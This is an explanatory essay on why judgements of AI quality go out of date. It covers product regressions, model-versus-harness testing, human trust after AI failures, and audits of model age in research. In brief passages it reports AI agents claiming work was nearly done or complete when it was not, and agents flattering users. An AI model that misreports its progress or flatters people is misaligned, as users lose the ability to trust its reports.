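About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted message were likely to go to the same wrong server. Someone who got a bad answer and asked again in the same conversation may have seen several failures with a single cause. Customers who used Claude through Google's cloud were almost unaffected, so their reports would have contradicted everyone else's.

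In spring 2026 the faults were in the product. On 14 April Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported complaints that Claude had got worse. Nine days later Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting from high to medium, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
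- On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from conversations that had been idle for an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn instead of once, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed this on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

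The March bug accidentally discarded the model's earlier reasoning, much as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did on purpose. Performance suffered in both cases.

None of the three changes affected developers who called the models directly through the API. A programmer using Claude Code in early April would have been right to report a decline, even though a tester using the API would have correctly found Claude as good as ever.

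Anthropic's own tests missed much of this. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm from the new system prompt, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. Ordinary users have even less chance of catching a small decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 80% to 77%, a tester would need nearly 3,000 tries before the drop and as many after.

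These accounts come from Anthropic, the company at fault, and outsiders can't check its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand. The faults it reported are easier to believe, since it gains little by inventing them. They were the sort of mistakes that any frequently updated software has, and involved no malice or loss of ability in the model. Because of such mistakes, a task that worked in February could fail in April and work again in May.

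Changes to a model can reverse its behaviour as well. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how models respond in long conversations with users who may be losing touch with reality. In August 2025 another team found that ChatGPT-5, used through the API, behaved badly about ten times as often as it behaved well. In October the new study found good behaviour far more common than bad. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both studies, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation for the reversal.

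### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

The best-known claim of this kind is about GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked the models whether a given number was prime and told them to think step by step. In the revised version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and they took the study as proof.

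Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the preferred guess had changed.

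The study also reported that less of GPT-4's code ran directly than before. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the June version had started adding explanatory text around its code, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

The revised figures complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test, and the March version scored 84% on the mixture. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50%. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately used hard composites, with no factor below 30, whereas about 95% of composites in that range have one. The March version could apparently identify the easier composites, so Narayanan and Kapoor were too harsh in calling all the models "equally awful".

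Their main point is better supported. The June version mostly stopped writing out its steps, and its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the decline therefore came from the June version ignoring an instruction, which is weak evidence of what it could have done if it had worked through the problem.

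Narayanan and Kapoor explained that a model gets its capabilities from its long initial training, while cheaper later training mostly changes which of those capabilities it displays. This explanation fits GPT-4 better than newer models, since later training seems to have improved the reasoning models' actual ability to plan. They also accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability. A firm's program that relied on GPT-4's step-by-step answers no longer worked in June, though the model may still have been able to produce them.

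### The four-cell test

A tester can find out whether the model or the wrapper made the difference by running the old and new models in both the old and new wrappers. This gives four configurations, or cells.

Suppose the office worker's firm has a technician who can do this. He takes 20 past months that she has already reconciled by hand, so he knows the right answers, and runs all of them in each cell. These results are invented:

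| | Old wrapper | New wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| New model | 5 of 20 (25%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The new model alone adds 15 points to the success rate, and the new wrapper alone adds 35. If the two effects simply added up, changing both would bring the rate to 60%. Changing both brought it to 80%, so the joint effect is another 20 points, perhaps because the new wrapper can run code and the new model writes better code.

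The new wrapper improved results more than the new model did. It added 35 percentage points with the old model and 55 with the new one, while the new model added 15 points in the old wrapper and 35 in the new one. Someone who had tested only the old product and the new one would have seen successes rise from 2 to 16 and probably credited the new model.

With only 20 tries per cell, some of these conclusions are much firmer than others. If the new model made no difference in the old wrapper, a gap as wide as 2 against 5 would still appear about 41% of the time. If the wrapper made no difference with the old model, a gap as wide as 2 against 9 would appear only about 3% of the time. The joint effect is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −16 to +56 points. The technician would need roughly 135 tries per cell for an 80% chance of detecting a true joint effect of 20 points.

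The size of the joint effect also depends on the scale used to measure it. The new model multiplies the odds of success by 3, and the new wrapper multiplies them by about 7.4. Multiplying the old product's odds of 2 to 18 by both factors gives a predicted success rate of 71%, or about 14 of 20. The technician observed 16, so there is hardly any joint effect on this scale.

Larger experiments have the same problem. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, scored from 82.1% to 93.6% depending on the harness. Yet the test of whether harnesses affect some models more than others gave a p-value of 0.07, which the paper calls suggestive.

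CORE-Bench provides a real example with a much stronger joint effect. It combines the maintainers' own scores in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* with one from Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code*, all from before the marking corrections:

| | CORE-Agent (older harness) | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Changing either part alone lowered the score by about 9 points, and changing both raised it by 27. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so each 9-point drop is only four tasks and could be chance. Adding the two drops would predict a loss of about 18 points, and the actual result was about 45 points higher, a gap too large to be explained that way. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests two possible causes. Anthropic may have tuned the newer model to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's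 detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one.

Testing the newer model and the new software separately misses the combination that works. A firm that put the newer model into its old software would have found no improvement and might have decided to wait for the next release, while one that tried the new software with its old model would have rejected the software.

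### Running the test fairly

Everything except the model and the wrapper should stay the same. *MedicalHarness* (2026) keeps the tasks, the exact model checkpoint, the software that runs the model, the amount of text the model can see and the deadline fixed when it swaps wrappers. The technician should also use one prompt and one marking rule. If a wrapper changes the reasoning setting by default, as Claude Code did in March 2026, he has to either count that as part of the wrapper or set it by hand in all four cells.

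He should mix the order of the runs instead of finishing one cell before starting the next. If he had run one cell on the worst day of the routing fault in August 2025 and another a week later, he would have mistaken the fault for an effect of the model or the wrapper. He should start a new conversation for every run for the same reason.

It also helps to run one configuration twice to see how much its answers vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Differences of that size between an old and a new configuration could be due to chance alone.

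### When one of the cells is missing

Companies retire old models, and then nobody outside can run them in either wrapper. If the technician kept the original prompts, files and results, he can still run the new model in the old wrapper and compare its score with the old model's. In the example, he would get 5 successes against the recorded 2. He can also run the new model in the new wrapper, where it gets 16. But he can't recover the old model's score of 9 in the new wrapper, so he can't tell how much of the 55-point gain from the new wrapper depended on having the new model.

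A recorded score is also weaker evidence than a fresh one, because the provider's servers and the marking may have changed since. If a model's weights are published, a firm can avoid most of this problem by keeping its own copy. For other models, the best remedy is to run all four cells during the notice period before the old model is withdrawn.

The office worker has no technician and can use only the app. She can't keep the rest of the product fixed while she changes the model, but she can change the app's available settings one at a time, such as the model in the menu, the reasoning setting or the use of tools. If the firm also has API access, sending the same files and request directly to the model shows roughly what it does without the app's hidden instructions, though the app may be using a different version.

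If she can't separate the model from the product, she should record the result as a fact about the product, with the date, the model name shown in the menu, her subscription and the settings. She should write "Failed in the app on 12 October with reasoning on high" rather than "the model can't do it", because the first is what she observed. She can also keep one past month with a known answer and run it again before relying on the product. A single success won't prove that the product still works, but several failures on a month it used to get right would be a good reason to check this month's list by hand.

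## How do people change their beliefs after seeing an AI system fail?

Most people don't keep careful records of a chatbot's failures. They see it get something wrong, form an impression and act on it. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people chose between forecasts made by an algorithm and forecasts made by a human, in some cases themselves. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and his colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

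Later work also found the opposite. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect the researchers called algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants generally weren't told how accurate the advice was.

The algorithms in these early experiments each did one job, whereas a chatbot does thousands, so anyone who sees it fail at one task also has to decide what that failure implies about its other tasks.

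### What errors do to a bid

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured people's reactions to errors by asking them to pay for an AI tool. The 577 American participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to a branching diagram of seven. The researchers controlled the outcomes so that each participant saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

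Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price instead of their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

The average bid was 27 cents after people saw the tool make one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If people bid 50 cents times their estimate of the tool's chance of success, their estimates were 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool had succeeded in 90%, 70% and 50% of the attempts they saw.

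The bids may have been low because participants had to write the prompts themselves, and either doubted their prompts or wanted payment for the effort. The small size of the drop in bids is more surprising. When the tool's visible success rate fell by 40 points, the estimate implied by the bids fell by only 12. By Bayes' rule, someone would react this weakly if they gave their earlier experience with AI as much weight as about 23 tries. Participants' doubts about their own prompts could also explain some of the weak reaction, but they don't seem to have abandoned the tool because they saw it err.

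Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Failing at something easy

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people's beliefs about an AI change more when it fails an easy problem than when it fails a hard one. They gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so a mistake on an easy problem was no stronger evidence of poor overall performance than a mistake on a hard one.

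In a study by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the problems that people find easiest and 65% of those that people find hardest. Each participant then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem, saw its result on a different problem, and estimated again. Participants judged ChatGPT's failures partly by how hard the problems are for people, though less so than when they judged another person's failures. From the slope that Dreyfuss and Raux report, a failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, compared with about 11 points more when the problem-solver was another person.

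This result conflicts with the bidding experiment less than it seems to. Five percentage points of a 50-cent reward are worth about two and a half cents. Anthis and colleagues measured a difference of about one cent, with a standard error of about one cent, so their experiment can't rule out a difference of two and a half cents. When they asked participants how useful they expected AI to be, easy errors lowered the answers significantly more than hard ones did. Easy failures probably reduce people's stated confidence a little, but it is still unclear whether they change what people do.

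Both studies suggest that the error itself matters more than how silly it looks. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports a similar result for an AI that marks people near railway tracks in images. Participants lowered its rating by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about another 12 if the person was easy to see.

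Strange mistakes can also put people off. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had answered the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is as unhelpful as advice on baby food, but a person might plausibly make the first mistake. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

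Trust in the chatbot, Dewey, fell 75% more among parents who saw the stranger mistakes than among the others. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to Dewey over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey, roughly 6 and 15 people, so there is little evidence about actual use. Dewey's answers were mostly very good, and the parents who turned it down after seeing the stranger mistakes did so because of how it failed.

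### From one task to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how far people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

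People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, because they saw no connection between, say, a television sitcom and arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would do little to raise people's confidence in the model's chemistry, but a wrong answer would probably lower it.

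Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted human expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. They scored each model by how well the expectations matched its results, and varied how heavily a misplaced expectation of success counted. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight (0.569) for a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, but lowest (0.379) for a user who insists on 99% confidence, below even Alpaca, a small early model (0.392). They attribute this to people seeing a capable model answer one question well, expecting it to answer related questions too, and trusting it on some that it gets wrong.

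In that reversal, the scores at 99% differ by only slightly more than 0.01, and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT in place of people. The result is reasonable evidence that a stronger model can cause overconfidence, but it does little to show that anyone would have been safer with Alpaca.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested over-generalisation with real choices. Their participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and saw whether each choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both problems labelled blue and problems labelled green, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on blue problems and 23% on green ones. At the end, participants decided who should do ten more problems of each colour.

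The best plan was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI, which would yield an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2, and giving everything to humans 10.1. Yet when the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it everything and 55% chose the best plan. When the researchers presented it as a plain black box, 15% gave it everything and 73% chose the best plan.

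So people over-generalise from successes as well as failures. In this experiment, too much trust was the smaller mistake. The over-trusting group lost about one correct answer in 20, while someone who rejected the AI altogether after watching it lose to humans on the easy problems would have lost more than four.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after they see evidence that they aren't. Ordinary experience with AI may not correct this expectation. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in economic decisions, such as how much money to risk. The predictions were much closer to humans' choices than to GPT-4o's, and people with more experience of AI were no more accurate. The study was about preferences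 rather than mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence about failures.

### People who carried on

Experiments with small payments may not reflect how people react when a failure has serious consequences for them. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in spring 2025. One business owner had asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. She repeatedly received messages that the work was nearly done, but the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself, yet she kept using the chatbot. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in some investment advice told the researchers that the chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable."

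In one interview study, users who felt that AI had made them more capable did not much change how they used it, even after serious errors. But the researchers recruited only daily users, so the study left out anyone who had given up on AI after a bad failure. A less serious problem is that several of the researchers work at Google, which sells a chatbot.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, who read about five kinds of failure, such as an agent reporting work it had never done, and said whether they had experienced each one. Those who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than those who only thought it plausible. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Experiencing a failure may make it seem less serious, perhaps because people learn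 how to deal with it. But people who find failures tolerable are also more likely to become experienced users. The study also left out cases where an agent wasn't good enough at the task, which may be what happened to the office worker.

Before showing participants any examples, Mittal and colleagues asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of a kind the study covered, and their answers included 14 of the study's 23 kinds. Of the 16 people later asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but no participant had brought it up unprompted. Across all 23 kinds, how often people recalled a failure did not correlate with how often they had experienced it. The failures people remember are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI product fails and what it fails at.

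Common complaints also change. The same researchers sorted failures that people had described on Reddit. Agents that ignored instructions or departed from the agreed plan fell from 31% of reported failures in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026, while the share about agents that wasted resources or stopped at the wrong time rose. These are shares of complaints, so they don't prove that agents became better at following instructions, but they suggest that someone whose opinion dates from early 2025 may be worried about a problem that now makes up a smaller share of complaints.

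### Do experts do better?

Even experienced forecasters have underestimated AI progress, though they should be less influenced than most people by one bad experience with a chatbot. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In its 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, but it happened in 2025.

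Experts have also expected too much of AI. Before METR's first trial with software developers, economists predicted that AI would cut the time for a task by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted a saving of 24%, and after months of work they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still training radiologists five years later.

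In these few cases, experts underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how much it would help people at work. They may have assumed too readily that better scores would lead to more help at work, but these forecasts are too few to establish this. The low forecasts of test scores may mean that experts gave too much weight to old failures, but they may instead have expected obstacles that never appeared, or overlooked how quickly developers improve on a benchmark once it becomes well known.

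### The missing experiment

None of this research tests whether people take into account how old a failure is. Testing that would require replacing the AI partway through an experiment, which researchers usually avoid. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, then revise their judgement after an AI recommendation. They used AI partly because its behaviour stays the same throughout, which makes the results easier to interpret. Vafa and colleagues do recommend repeating their survey over time, but their reason is that people's understanding of language models may change.

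There is good reason to suspect that people give old failures too much weight. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, participants learned only how the option they chose had performed, as is often the case outside experiments. Someone who trusts a chatbot too much keeps using it and runs into its mistakes, while someone who gives up on it sees no new results. Too much pessimism can therefore last longer than too much optimism. Dreyfuss and Raux also built a mathematical model in which people expect AI to struggle with the tasks that humans find hard. These people adopt an improving technology later than they should, and then use it for too many tasks. This pattern follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet observed it.

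Karpathy's remark about people who still judge AI by last year's free chatbot fits this suspicion, but it is an anecdote. METR's second trial provides evidence against the suspicion, since many of its developers were unwilling to work without AI despite the first trial's result. However, they had used the newer tools themselves rather than just hearing that the tools were better.

Several experiments show that people over-generalise from one task to another. People may also fail to discount older failures, but there appears to be no published experiment in which researchers show people a failure, tell some of them that the maker has since replaced the model, and measure whether they change their minds.

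Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could use the bidding design with two real versions of a model, an old one that fails on half of the diagrams and a newer one that fails on fewer. Two groups would watch the old version fail five times out of ten. One group would then bid to use that version, while the other would learn that a new version had replaced it and bid to use the new one. A third group would bid on the new version without having seen any failures.

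If the first two groups bid the same, people are ignoring the replacement. If the second group bids as much as the third, it is treating the old failures as irrelevant. The new version's actual success rate would show how much the chance was worth. The researchers should also run the experiment with a replacement that is no better than the old version, because people who believe every upgrade announcement would look well calibrated whenever the upgrade was real.

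## How old are the models behind published findings?

If the office worker distrusts her own impressions of a chatbot, she might look for published research and find an article whose abstract concludes that language models can't reliably match payments. But the researchers tested specific models, perhaps a year or more before she reads about it. Three audits from 2026 measured how old the models in published research are.

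### Points behind the best model

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 results, 18,574 tested at least one named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. The study compared the best model in each of these papers with the best one publicly available at the time of the tests.

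They needed a single scale for models that had taken different tests, and chose the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. A plain average of benchmark scores would favour models that had taken only easy tests. The index instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every candidate together. In a common form of the theory, a model's expected score is:

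expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. σ is the same logistic function that METR uses for time horizons. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful. One-generation upgrades, such as from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, averaged about 12 points in the four cases Gringras and Salahshoor checked. The index measures general ability, and its benchmarks don't directly cover clinical or legal work.

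In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, or a little less than a generation. This figure depends on the test date, which most papers don't give. Gringras and Salahshoor found one in only 18.4% of the 4,757 full texts they could check. For the rest, they assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, because the best available model was weaker then. Among the 746 papers that state a test date and whose model has a score, the median gap is 3.52 points.

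The last two figures are so close that the usual delay may be nearer a year than six months. A much smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), lists several journal articles that appeared 8 to 16 months after the researchers ran their models. But researchers who record their test dates may also choose better models, and they aren't typical in other ways (28% of the medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of the programming papers). Either way, 10.45 points may well overstate how far behind researchers were when they ran their tests.

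The gap on the day of publication was about 15 points. This gap matters more to a reader, and calculating it doesn't require guessing the test date. The best score on the index rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so someone who reads the median paper a year after it appears is learning about a model some 27 points, or more than two generations, behind the best.

Many papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which is one source of error. Gringras and Salahshoor counted these as tests of GPT-3.5. When they assigned newer models to the later papers instead, the median gap at the time of testing fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points.

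The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, because the models in published papers were improving about two thirds as fast as the best ones. In early 2026, the best model in a new paper was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

Papers with negative conclusions did not lag further behind than papers with positive ones. Their estimated lag was 0.29 points smaller, a difference that could easily be chance. Sceptical researchers therefore don't seem to be getting their results by picking unusually old models.

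### Older models, cheaper models and missing details

The model's age is only one reason a paper may underestimate current AI. Researchers may also have chosen a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available, or not reported the settings they used. Gringras and Salahshoor report these problems separately because each needs a different remedy.

The study measured the effect of cheaper models using 4,014 papers whose model had a stronger sibling from the same family, released within 90 days of it. The median difference between siblings was 12.63 points, but this depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the siblings were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which excludes those papers and lowers the median to 8.54. The difference also had to be positive, because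 the comparison included only papers whose model had a stronger sibling.

The evidence that papers leave out test details is firmer. Among papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts state whether it was on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools state whether the researchers provided any. The reasoning setting alone made a large difference to Grok-4-1's results on the car-wash question, so a reader who doesn't know the setting can't tell what a failure means.

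Small handicaps can add up to a large loss. If nine handicaps each preserved 90% of a model's performance and their effects multiplied, 39% would remain. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a chain of nine steps that lowers a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. Six of the steps are estimates from loosely related comparisons, and the other three change the model as well as the setting, so the chain illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't measure a real loss.

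Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. They had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read every abstract, and it put about 42% in this group. They then compared its labels with those that two people had given to 231 papers, found that it had missed about a quarter of the general claims, and raised the estimate to correct for this. The two people sometimes disagreed, and the estimate is 50.2% using one person's labels and 58.6% using the other's. About half is a safe summary, and the share has been rising.

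These abstracts state that AI cannot do the task, the fourth of the office worker's possible claims, but the evidence supports the second or third at best. That would be a mistake even if the model were new. It is worse when the model is old, because a statement about "AI" is undated and readers will assume it covers whatever they are using now.

### Slow trials or old choices?

Medicine has the strictest standards of evidence among these fields, but the models in its published studies are also seriously out of date. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. They measured evaluation lag, the time between the release of the newest model mentioned in a study and the study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters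 (about four months) to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months).

Some of this rise is automatic, because the lag grows by one quarter every quarter when researchers keep testing a model that its company has stopped updating. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if researchers had kept testing the same mix of models as in 2023, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. Researchers did move to newer models, but only fast enough to offset 56% of the ageing.

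The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of model rather than to the time trials need for ethical approval, recruitment, follow-up and review. Of the 58 trials whose lag they could calculate, 62% named a model family that its maker had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. The other 22 trials named a family still in development, and their lag was almost the same as in other studies.

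Their argument is weaker than it looks, because slow trials could produce both of these patterns. Suppose a team began a trial in mid-2023 with ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and published it in 2025. The team chose a current product, but OpenAI had stopped updating the model by the time the article appeared, so the audit would count this as a trial of a discontinued model.

The comparison among the 22 trials is also limited by how the models were dated. Abstracts usually name a family such as GPT-4, not a dated snapshot, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed that each study used the family's latest release at the time of publication. A trial that spent two years testing the first GPT-4 would get the same lag as a preprint that tested the last one in a week. This makes delays very hard to detect within families that are still in development. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that 22 trials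 can't rule out an effect of slow research, but their dating method is a bigger obstacle to finding one.

Both causes probably contribute, but the audit can't show how much each one does. Their advice is still good. They suggest that researchers use the newest model available when they register a trial, or allow for replacing the model while the trial is running.

### The age of a model and the currency of a claim

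How much a model's age matters depends on what the study concludes. Iacono, of Charles Sturt University, distinguishes model age from claim currency. Model age is the number of days between the release of the newest model a paper tested and the paper's appearance. Claim currency is how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and products have changed.

He examined 40 papers that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, chosen to cover many subjects and kinds of publication. The median age of the newest model in each paper was 281 days, with a range from 11 to 939. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, though three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had models between 455 and 722 days old. Only seven of the 40 identified a model precisely enough to determine which version was used.

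Only three papers clearly reran some of their tests on a successor model. One of them shows that even a journal article can be updated shortly before publication. Kliem and colleagues tested ChatGPT's advice on prolonged epileptic seizures with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and 2024, then added GPT-4o and GPT-5 in August 2025, the month their article appeared.

Iacono picked the papers by hand, with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro helping to find and check them, and nobody else coded them independently. He says the counts describe these 40 papers and not the field, but his distinction doesn't depend on the counts. For example, Colbran and colleagues studied what students thought of a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a model that was 758 days old when the article appeared. They had used GPT-5 to polish the article's English. A study of such an old model is poor evidence of what chatbots can do now, but students' reasons for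 trusting or avoiding a chatbot may have changed much less than the chatbots have.

Iacono expects claims about what models can do, and about which model is best, to go out of date fastest. Claims about how a product behaves, such as what it refuses or how much it costs, go out of date when the company changes the product. Claims about patterns of error vary in how long they hold, because a newer model may make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Claims about effects on people and institutions often hold longer, though they still depend partly on the model. Iacono proposes this ranking without having measured any half-lives, despite the paper's title.

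### Novices in a biology laboratory

A single study can contain claims of all these kinds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. Models already did very well on written questions. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Governments and AI companies worry that such models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, but written questions don't show whether a beginner can carry out the work.

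The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

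Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The confidence interval is very wide, running from a cut of about three quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

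In the 2025 trial, 95% of the beginners with access to models still failed, so access was far from enough. The result also makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, though it did not show that they were useless to beginners.

The article appeared in February 2026, 180 days after the last session, which is the delay that Gringras and Salahshoor assumed. By Iacono's rule, its newest model, GPT-5, was then 195 days old. But participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and did most of their work with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The researchers replaced the models as new ones came out, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend, but the trial's main result still describes the models of spring 2025.

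Iacono's categories help to sort its findings by how long they are likely to last:

| Kind of claim | Finding in the trial | What could make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do | Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents | A stronger model, or one with tools for analysing sequences |
| How a product behaves | Participants used models with the safety classifiers switched off | A different product, or the same one with its usual safeguards |
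| Patterns of error | Models gave useful steps for growing cells but were much less help with assembling DNA | Uneven progress between the two kinds of task |
| Effects on people | Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model | Models that can demonstrate a technique or watch someone try it |

The internet-only group's success rate doesn't depend on a language model, so it remains useful evidence of how hard the work is for beginners. A new trial would still need its own control group, because its participants and laboratory would differ.

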